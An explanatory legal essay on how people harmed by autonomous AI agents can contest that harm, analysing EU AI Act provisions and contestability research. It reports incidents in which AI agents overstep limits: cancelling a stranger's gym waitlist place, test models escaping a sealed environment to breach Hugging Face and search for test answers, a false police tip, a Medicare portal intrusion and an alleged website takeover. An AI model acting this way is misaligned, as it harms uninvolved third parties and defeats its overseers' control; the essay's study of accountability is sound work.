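# Who can contest harm caused by autonomous AI agents when no individual right exists

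## AI agents, the people they act for and the people they harm

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and changes things in the world without a person approving each step. Agents book travel, sort email, write and run code, and answer a company's customers. They are not new, but Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, observes that those that run personal errands have become more mainstream. In law, an agent is a person authorized to act for someone else. An AI agent does not meet that definition because software is not a legal person.

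A person harmed by an AI agent may have had no dealings with the agent, its owner or its maker. Much of the law written specifically for AI is preventive regulation, which imposes duties before harm occurs and relies on public authorities to enforce them. What the harmed person can do is a separate question of contestation, which means challenging an act before someone who can examine it and order a correction, compensation or a halt. This may be a court, a regulator or an independent complaint handler.

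### A place on a gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported what may be the country's first known cyber attack by an AI agent acting on its own. The Next Web also covered the incident in *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. A man identified only as Andrew had set up an agent with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools such as calendars, websites and messaging services. He ran it on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. He asked the agent to book him into a popular gym class, and it did. It also found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the place of the person who was first, as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

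Andrew told the agent to put the person back, but the booking system did not allow it to add another customer to the list, so the person would have to rejoin at the back. They had been next in line, and nobody appears to have told them that they had lost their place. Andrew moved up one position. He then had the agent write to the software's supplier about the fault.

In The Next Web's version, the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked to move up, but in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked first. The order matters because a user who asks an agent to move him up a queue looks more responsible for what follows than one who learns of it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-intelligence agency, described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve", which fits either order. The story as a whole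 is also in some doubt. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age found readers who discounted his account for that reason. ASD's notice repeats the ABC's report without confirming it. The legal questions stay the same even if a sceptic treats the facts as hypothetical.

In the gym incident, Andrew is the *user*, the person or firm for whom the agent acts. Anthropic is a *developer*, a company that builds the model or the agent (EU law calls it the provider). Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, has a similar role for the software around the model. He told Information Age that nobody had specified which Claude model was running, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do this sort of thing. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts an agent to work under its own authority. The incident had no deployer because Andrew ran the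 agent himself at home, but the gym would have been one if it had used its own agent to manage bookings. The customer who lost the place is the *affected third party*, someone harmed by an agent's act who is not its user, deployer or developer.

That still leaves out the gym and its software supplier, whose system allowed the cancellation. According to The Next Web, technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that four parties might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the vulnerable system.

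### Agents for a consumer, for a company and for no customer

Andrew's agent acted for a consumer. The person it harmed would have to pursue a private individual, who may be hard to find and have little money, or turn to the companies that supplied his tools.

An agent may also act for a company, most commonly in customer-service chat, where the firm is both user and deployer. A customer harmed by such an agent is an affected third party under the definition above, but at least knows the firm's name and usually has a contract with it. A stranger to the firm, such as a person whose address its agent wrongly passes to a debt collector, has neither advantage.

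Laboratories also run agents in tests, where the developer, the deployer and the user are the same company. These tests have no customer, and the people affected have no reason to know about them.

The clearest case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The system had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyber attacks in an environment it believed it had sealed, and the models had escaped and searched for the answers to the test.

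OpenAI's technical report followed in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

Hugging Face is a company that has a security team and can make itself heard publicly, but others affected by the same incident were smaller. OpenAI said its models had also entered four accounts on four other services, and that in two of them the models had only read information. Axios identifies one account holder as a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing firm, and another as a user of a service it does not name. These account holders were strangers to both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

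A much smaller case was the false tip to the Philadelphia police, described in an Associated Press account carried by Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to suggest it might know something about a killing listed there. The submission was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. The department did not learn of it until Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, 81 days later. A more plausible tip could have hurt the victim's family and anyone it seemed to implicate, among others. None of them would have been Anthropic's customers, and the model was not working for a customer either.

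### Harm, legal wrong, right of action, remedy

This section distinguishes four ideas that people often confuse in ordinary speech. A *harm* is a setback to someone's interests, such as lost money, a broken arm or a lost place in a queue. A *legal wrong* is a breach of a legal duty. A *private right of action* is a private person's power to sue over a breach of a statute. The statute may grant this power, or courts may read it into the statute. A *remedy* is what the decision-maker can order at the end of the process, such as paying money, correcting a record or stopping the conduct.

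Harm, a wrong, a right to sue and a remedy can each occur without the others. A baker who opens across the road from another baker and takes half the trade causes harm but commits no wrong. Someone who speeds down an empty road commits a wrong without harming anyone. The false tip was nearly like this, because whatever rule it may have broken, its effect was one more item of spam. A factory that files its emissions report late may owe the state a fine, but the neighbours cannot sue over it. A tenant may win a case about a noisy party, though no order can give back the night's sleep. There can also be a remedy without a right to sue, as when a regulator makes a firm refund customers who could not have sued it themselves.

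The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* classes the gym incident as an AI incident and lists economic or property harm and reputational harm. The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. Even if the entry is entirely correct, a finding of harm does not establish that anyone broke the law, or that the removed customer could do anything about it.

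A private right of action always belongs to a particular statute. A person who cannot sue for breach of an AI statute may still have a claim in negligence, in contract or under data-protection law arising from the same event. Showing that a victim cannot sue at all therefore requires ruling out these other claims as well.

### Four ways to have no right

Saying that a harmed stranger has no individual right can mean that nobody did anything unlawful, which can happen in two ways with AI agents. The act may be lawful whoever does it, like opening the bakery, or the law may forbid it only to someone with a certain state of mind, which no human being had. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives an example from Bloomberg's reporting. Breaking the chief US statute against hacking requires intent, which is difficult to show when an agent acted by itself.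 Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that agents could do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning does not establish that nobody would be liable in every such case. Delaney, speaking of Australia, saw room in the present law for claims against reckless individuals and against businesses whose services were defective.

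The lack of an individual right can also mean that someone broke a rule that only a public authority may enforce. After the Hugging Face breach, the attorney general of Alabama, the state's chief legal officer, sent OpenAI a subpoena. Alabama's attorney general and 14 others also asked the company to preserve its documents, as Tuquero reports. An attorney general chooses whether to open an investigation, what to demand and when to drop the matter. The Modal Labs customer may welcome the investigation, and may have some claim of its own under other law, but it controls none of these decisions.

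Sometimes the person harmed has a right to sue over the breach, but the law does not recognize the injury. Many courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and claims for anxiety or lost time may fare no better. In US federal courts, the problem can arise at the outset under the doctrine of standing, which requires a claimant to have enough of a stake in the dispute. In other systems, it tends to arise later, when the court considers compensation.

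Finally, a person may have a right but be unable to use it, because they don't know that anything happened, don't know who did it, or would face costs far above what the claim could bring in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. When Anthropic disclosed this, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If organisations can miss an intrusion into their own systems, a gym member who finds they have moved down the waiting list is unlikely to suspect an AI agent. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, said of the Hugging Face breach that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening.

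These obstacles need different solutions. Where nobody did wrong, only a new duty will help. Where only an authority may enforce the rule, a legislature could let individuals sue or oblige the authority to hear their complaints. Where the law does not recognise the injury, the rules on what courts compensate must change. Where people have a right but cannot use it, they need notice, evidence and an inexpensive place to bring the claim. One person can also face several of these obstacles. If a legislature gave the removed gym member a right to sue, the member would still not know there was anything to sue about.

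### Three test cases

The cases below serve to try out each route to redress. One is real and two are thought experiments.

> In the *waitlist case*, an agent acting for one customer of a gym removes another customer from first place on a waiting list. The agent's user did not expressly approve the removal, and the agent cannot reverse it. Nobody tells the customer who lost the place, who loses no money and suffers no other harm.

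This case is the Australian incident without the disputed details. It mainly illustrates a right that its holder cannot use. Someone interfered with another person's booking, and at least one legal system very likely has a rule against that. But the customer lost only about the value of a gym class and does not know about the loss. With one added assumption, the case also illustrates a rule that only an authority may enforce. Suppose an AI law required the developer to run a safety test before release and left enforcement to a regulator, and the developer skipped the test. (Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened.) The breach would then have harmed the customer, but only the regulator could enforce the law.

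> In the *crowding-out case*, a driving-test centre releases forty appointments at eight in the morning. Sixty people have told their agents to book one. The agents follow the booking page's terms and take every appointment within seconds. A learner who tries to book by hand finds none left that day or any day after.

The learner is harmed, but on these facts nobody has wronged them. No agent removes anyone, deceives anyone or exploits a fault, and each user wants only what the learner wants. If any one of the sixty users had stayed away, another agent would have taken the slot. The learner would have found a free appointment only if at least 21 of them had stayed away, and so cannot point to any one user whose agent made the difference. The case is still hypothetical as far as the reports go, and The Next Web cites *Wired*'s reminder that most people have never used an agent. But crowding-out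 takes only sixty agents in this example, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* predicts that billions could soon be acting for people.

> In the *data-access case*, an agent looking for a document for its user opens a stranger's medical records in a system it has no permission to enter. It doesn't copy, change or share the records, and the user never sees their contents. The stranger later learns of the access from a log.

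When an AI agent reads a stranger's medical records without permission, the law may not recognise an injury. Many legal systems give people rights over their personal records, so the stranger has some basis for showing that somebody broke a rule. It is harder to show what the stranger has lost. Most patients would say they have an interest in who or what goes through their records, even if nothing comes of it, but one might doubt that there was any harm if no human has read the file. Unauthorised access can also burden people before any misuse occurs. After its breach, Hugging Face advised users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. That takes each user a few minutes and perhaps causes some worry, and courts differ on whether either is enough to count as harm.

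## What a harmed person needs before contesting an agent's act

A person can have a good claim over something an AI agent did and never bring it. People also easily confuse contesting an act with explanation, logging and oversight. Suppose an airline's service agent cancels a passenger's seat while rearranging the trip for someone else on the same booking. She would learn from an explanation why the agent did it. A log would record the cancellation and the steps that led to it. Oversight would have given an employee the chance to stop the agent. All three could be in place and she would still have no seat. She contests the cancellation when she takes it to someone at the airline who has to consider her complaint and can give the seat back or pay for another.

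Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some people a right to an explanation. This can help them bring a challenge, but it does not oblige anybody to reconsider. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that an organisation is accountable only if some forum can question it, judge it and require a correction, and that a log may be evidence before that forum but cannot replace it.

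To get as far as such a forum, a harmed person generally has to meet five conditions:

1. They learn that something happened to them.
2. They learn that an AI agent did it.
3. They find out who answers for the agent.
4. They obtain a record of what the agent did.
5. They reach someone with the power to correct it.

People do not always need all five. The airline passenger can complain to the airline without knowing whether software or a clerk cancelled her seat. But anyone who wants a correction must know that the act happened and reach an office with the power to correct it.

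### Learning that something happened

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also linked the activity to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian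 government websites* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing earlier test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. The AI-incident blog Bot Mutiny reports in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) that the company had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account.

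The developer took almost eight weeks to notice what its own agent had done and another four to tell Services Australia. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but it learned of the intrusion from the company responsible.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. If the agent had reached them, the patients would have waited even longer to find out. OpenAI would have had to notice the access, and then the agency would have had to read OpenAI's email, work out whose records the agent had opened and write to those people. The stranger in the data-access case learns of the access from a log, which assumes that somebody reads the log and thinks the stranger should know.

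Services Australia had one advantage over most harmed people. It learned from a single email that something had happened, that a model had done it, and which company the model belonged to. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes Australian government plans for a new regulator that could penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. A rapid review commissioned by the government also recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government accepted the recommendation and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Under both proposals, companies would notify the government, which would still have to decide whether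 to tell anybody else.

The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to public authorities, which can then investigate. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But Article 73 does not require the provider to inform the person harmed, and it gives that person no right to see the report. It also would not cover most of the incidents described so far. An agent that books gym classes is very unlikely to count as high-risk, and OpenAI's research agent was an internal system that the company had not put on the market.

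Outsiders may also have incidents to report. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for giving users, civil-society groups and academics no structured way to do so. They also objected that the draft assumes one faulty system behind each incident. As a counter-example, they cited the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone coordinating them. In the crowding-out case, likewise, none of the sixty agents did anything wrong, so a provider that looked only at its own agent would find nothing to report. Broader guidelines might bring such events to an authority's attention, but the learner without an appointment would still need someone with a reason to act on the report.

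### Finding the agent and whoever answers for it

An agent that fills in a web form or uses its user's account can leave much the same traces as a person would. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a customer or co-worker may see only that a record has changed. They will probably suspect a clerk, a technical fault or their own memory. Sometimes this makes little difference, because a business that owes a customer a booking still owes it regardless of who deleted it. It matters more when the business refuses to help, because a person who does not suspect an agent has no reason to approach its user or developer, or to invoke any law on AI.

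Someone who knows that an agent was involved may not know whose it was. The gym incident involved only one agent, yet the lawyer Hayden Delaney counted four parties that might be liable. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a newer arrangement in which a coordinating agent splits a request into smaller tasks and hands them to specialist agents, often from other companies. It chooses these agents as it works, so no human may have picked the combination, and the firm that deployed the coordinating agent may not know which others took part.

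Suppose a user asks an assistant from company X for a place in a full gym class. The assistant tells a booking agent from company Y to find one, and the booking agent asks a third agent, from company Z, to free up a place. Z's agent cancels a stranger's booking. X's agent never mentioned cancelling anything, Y's agent never touched the booking system, and Z's agent did what another agent asked and had no access to the user's original request. Unless somebody kept the agents' messages, the stranger will struggle to show which step went wrong, and a court will have little basis for dividing the blame. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the statute does not settle which of several companies should be held responsible.

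Srinivasan proposes two technical requirements. At every handoff between agents, a record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also have an identity that others can verify and trace to its developer, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent appears in it. The US standards agency, NIST, has already made agent identity a research priority, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording what agents do. She thinks a law is still needed to make companies use such tools.

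Srinivasan's remaining proposal is a legal rule for sharing liability when several companies' agents act together. One version would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That version would suit a harmed stranger best, because they would have to find only one company instead of three. It is harder on the developer, which may not know about the agents its own agent recruited. Srinivasan cites no court case that a claimant lost because of such a chain of agents, so she is predicting a problem with evidence. Her prediction seems reasonable, because it was hard to establish whose models had entered Hugging Face's systems until OpenAI came forward.

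An agent identifier could work like a car's number plate. A pedestrian can note the number and an authority can find the owner, although the owner's name does not appear on the car. An identifier would help only if the website asks for it and keeps it, and a person who runs open-source software at home may be able to remove or change it. If the identifier leads only to the developer, a stranger would still have no way to reach the user.

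### Records of what agents did, and ways to challenge it

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much of the route from an agent's act to a remedy an outsider can see in public documents. They follow an act through seven stages, which they call an action path:

- *Permission* settles who authorised the agent to do what.
- *Action* is the step that changes something in the world.
- *Trace* is the evidence that lets someone reconstruct that step.
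- *Checkpoint* is a point at which a person or a rule can stop the agent before the consequence.
- *Validation* is a check of the result that is sufficiently independent of the agent.
- *Recovery* stops, reverses, repairs or compensates for the effect.
- *Contestation* lets the user or another affected person challenge the act and obtain a review.

A harmed person can get stuck between any two stages of the path. For example, a company's complaints policy is useless to someone who cannot say which act they are complaining about.

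Their sample has 63 public items from 2020 onwards, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started with known works on agents and searched academic databases, official documentation and company engineering posts. An item qualified if it described a system that does more than answer in text, showed at least one mechanism connecting the model to the outside world, and gave enough detail to assess at least two functions. They later went through 917 database records and read 15 more candidates, but added none. One of the researchers then judged how visible each function was in each item.

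| What the public item shows | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (the tools and systems through which the agent acts) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential act | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
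| Recovery (a way to undo, repair or compensate for the effect) | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability (a way to challenge the act and obtain a review) | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(The rows for checkpoints, validators and recovery add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one item.)

Under the strict coding rules, an agent that only retried a failed task did not count as having a means of recovery, and a feedback form with no documented review counted as partial or unclear contestability. The only clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing AI systems that people can challenge, and it did not describe a working agent. Thirty items clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but Shi and DiFranzo found that this acknowledgment seldom came with notice to those people or a procedure they could use.

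The paper limits its claim to what is publicly visible. A company may have checkpoints and complaint procedures that it does not publish, and the counts do not show how often such controls exist or how well they work. No second person independently repeated the coding. The sampling probably widens the contrast too. To be included, an item had to show some mechanism linking the model to the outside world, which favours a high count for tool mediation. A research paper that introduces a coding agent also has little reason to discuss complaint procedures, which a company would more likely put in its terms of service or support pages.

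Public visibility is a fair thing to measure, though, when the harmed person is a stranger to the company. A complaint procedure that appears only in an internal manual doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know to ask for it.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest identifying each consequential act as well as the agent that performed it. The harmed person could quote the act's identifier when complaining, much as a customer quotes an order number, and would not need the user's original prompt or access to the agent's software. The company would say who reviews the challenge and what the reviewer can order. If a company refuses to hand over its records, a court can sometimes order it to, but by then the person needs a court case and usually a lawyer.

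The main objection to fuller records is privacy. A complete log of an office agent may contain colleagues' messages, customers' details and passwords, and an employer could use it to watch its staff. In the gym incident, the record that would help the removed customer includes Andrew's conversation with his agent. Shi and DiFranzo accept the objection and reject maximal logging. They would show each person only what they need. An engineer might see the full sequence of steps, while a harmed third party would see the act that affected them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and the available remedy.

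That addresses who may see the record better than how long to keep it. Deleting logs early protects the people who appear in them, but victims of agents tend to find out late. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' records after thirty days, it would have destroyed the evidence of the Medicare breach before its own staff found it. Shi and DiFranzo propose retention periods that vary with the kind of act, and a duty to preserve the relevant part once a dispute begins. That duty would not help someone who learns of the act only after the ordinary retention period has ended.

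### The waitlist case under the five conditions

The customer who was first on the gym's waiting list will probably not learn that anything happened. People do not often check their place in a queue, and someone who misses a popular class tends to assume demand was high. The gym could solve this, without any law on AI, by automatically messaging customers who lose their place on the list.

Even if the customer notices, they have no evidence that an agent was involved, and a fault in the booking system is the more obvious explanation. In the real incident, the agent's involvement became public because Andrew spoke about it. A customer who read the story would know him only by his first name and might not realise that the story concerned them.

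Finding out who is responsible for the agent is harder for the customer than for the gym. The gym or its software supplier may be able to trace the cancellation to an account, but could have good privacy reasons not to give one member's name to another. An identifier would not lead the customer to Andrew if it led only to Anthropic, which developed the model, or to OpenClaw, the software he ran himself.

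The best record is probably the conversation in which the agent told Andrew what it had done. He can keep or delete it. The supplier may have a log of the cancellation, and Anthropic may have some record of what its model produced. The customer can't get any of these records and has no particular reason yet to ask Anthropic for anything.

The harmed person's easiest task is reaching someone who can correct the mistake. The agent could not put the customer back on the list, but the gym's staff presumably could, even without knowing that an agent existed or whose it was. The staff might want some proof that the customer had been first, and they would have to act before the class, because afterwards the gym can offer only an apology or a place in another class.

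## Preventive AI laws and the remedies they leave out

Preventive regulation of AI works like food inspection. An inspector can close a dirty restaurant before anybody falls ill. If a customer is already ill, the inspector may also fine the restaurant, but the money goes to the state and the customer must seek compensation elsewhere.

### Duties, supervision and fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, most systems pose limited or no risk. The law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can get a loan.

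The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it and it records events. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements. A deployer, such as an employer that buys recruitment software, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

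Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against cyber attacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

National market surveillance authorities, a type of body that comes from product-safety law, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For most breaches, a company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%. Harmed people receive none of this money. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the AI Act expressly sends the fines to the EU's general budget.

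### What Articles 85, 86 and 77 offer

Article 85 of the AI Act gives a harmed person a right to complain, but no article gives them compensation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant authority. The complainant need not be the victim, so a consumer group or a journalist could complain about an agent that harmed somebody else.

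The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. But Article 85 sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to reach a decision, tell the complainant what it found, or do anything about the complainant's loss.

The legislators explained this choice in recital 170, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They wrote that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. This division of labour is reasonable, since product safety inspectors aren't expected to award damages either. But it depends on those existing remedies being good enough, and the legislators wrote the recital before third parties had much reason to complain about AI agents.

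Article 86 gives people the right to have a deployer explain what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a system listed in the Act's Annex III, excluding those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

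A rejected job applicant could meet all these conditions, but someone whose booking is cancelled by an agent acting for someone else very likely could not, because no deployer made a decision about them.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents created or kept under the Act. An equality body that suspects a recruitment tool is rejecting older applicants could look for evidence in the tool's test records. The applicants benefit if the body investigates, but they can't make it request the documents and have no right under Article 77 to see them.

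The first draft of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, contained neither a right to complain nor a right to an explanation. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised it that year in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* because people affected by AI systems could not complain to an authority or take one to court. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add a right to complain, a right to an explanation and a right to go to court against the authority. The final Act of 2024 includes the first two and allows representative actions through Article 110, but it omits the right to take the authority to court.

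### A complaint that an authority has to answer

The missing right already existed in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 77 lets people complain to a data protection authority about how their data was handled, and the authority must tell them the outcome. Article 78 lets them challenge the authority's decision in court, or sue the authority if they hear nothing for three months. Article 79 lets them sue the organisation that handled the data, whether or not they have complained to the authority.

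In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a complaint to a data protection authority can achieve, in case C-26/22 on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A court had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency, and a public register showed this for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years, which could make it harder to get a loan or rent a flat. Both people asked SCHUFA to delete the entries and, when it refused, complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse.

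The commissioner found that SCHUFA had acted lawfully. When the two complainants sued, he argued that a complaint was similar to a petition, so a court could check only whether he had dealt with it and told them the result. The Court of Justice disagreed and held that a court must be able to review the whole decision, including whether the authority got the facts and the law right. It also held that SCHUFA could not keep the entries for longer than the public register did.

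The AI Act lets a person complain to an authority under Article 85, but it gives them no right to challenge the authority if it fails to act. They may still be able to do so under national law in some countries, since Article 85 leaves other remedies untouched. They could also invoke the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But they would first have to persuade a court that the AI Act protects them personally, a point the GDPR settles in favour of people who complain under it.

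The weaker right has some merit. An authority that must give every complainant a decision that would hold up in court has less time for its own investigations, which may protect more people. Victims of AI agents often don't know they are victims, so they gain more from an authority that looks for problems than from a right to complain. But the Act could still have required authorities to give complainants a short, reasoned answer within a few months.

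### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators' stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national arrangements for governing and assessing AI systems were late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

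The amendments, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrite Article 77 and leave Articles 85 and 86 unchanged. But they still affect Article 86, because its right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and they postpone the rule that makes a system high-risk. A job applicant probably has no such right before December 2027, because no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could argue that the right has existed since August 2026, because Article 86 refers directly to that list. Few applicants would know to ask for an explanation, however, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved is also postponed until December 2027.

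Some people may never get the right to an explanation under Article 86. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the Act's rules for such systems apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore reject applicants for years without anyone owing them an explanation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights and human-rights groups, objects that this rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline.

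EDRi also lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates. Under the old wording, an equality body could request documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now has to ask that authority, which must grant access and, if necessary, get the documents from the company, so the equality body depends on how quickly the authority acts. But the new wording is no longer limited to high-risk systems. A body investigating a general-purpose agent may now be able to get documents about it, if the Act requires anyone to keep them.

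### Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions and advertising. This test works well for software with a single use, such as marking exams, but less well for an agent that can both book gym classes and sort job applications.

On one reading, such an agent is high-risk only if its provider offers it for one of the listed uses. On another, a provider that advertises its agent for any kind of office work has included recruitment, and must expressly exclude it to avoid the high-risk rules. The narrower reading fits better with the Act's focus on specific uses, but it means that whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it.

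Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider. A small firm that sets up a general agent to screen applicants could therefore take on duties designed for software makers. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

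Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. One of their examples is the requirement that people be able to stop a high-risk system. It assumes that stopping the system leaves things in a safe state, but an agent that places orders or makes payments may already have done something irreversible. They want technical standards and official guidance that take agents into account. These could prevent some harm, but a person harmed by an irreversible act needs compensation or a substitute for what they lost, and the Act provides neither.

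Even when an agent is classed as high-risk, a stranger it harms may not have a right to an explanation. Suppose a high-risk recruitment agent deletes an outsider's appointment from a shared calendar while arranging interviews. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the outsider could not, because they were not the subject of the hiring decision.

### The AI Office and the escaped agents

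The inquiries into this year's agent incidents are based on the rules for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay. Those rules began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains.

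The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises and order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve the logs a victim would need later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators. The new powers include periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for a company that keeps breaking the rules.

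By early September the Commission was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

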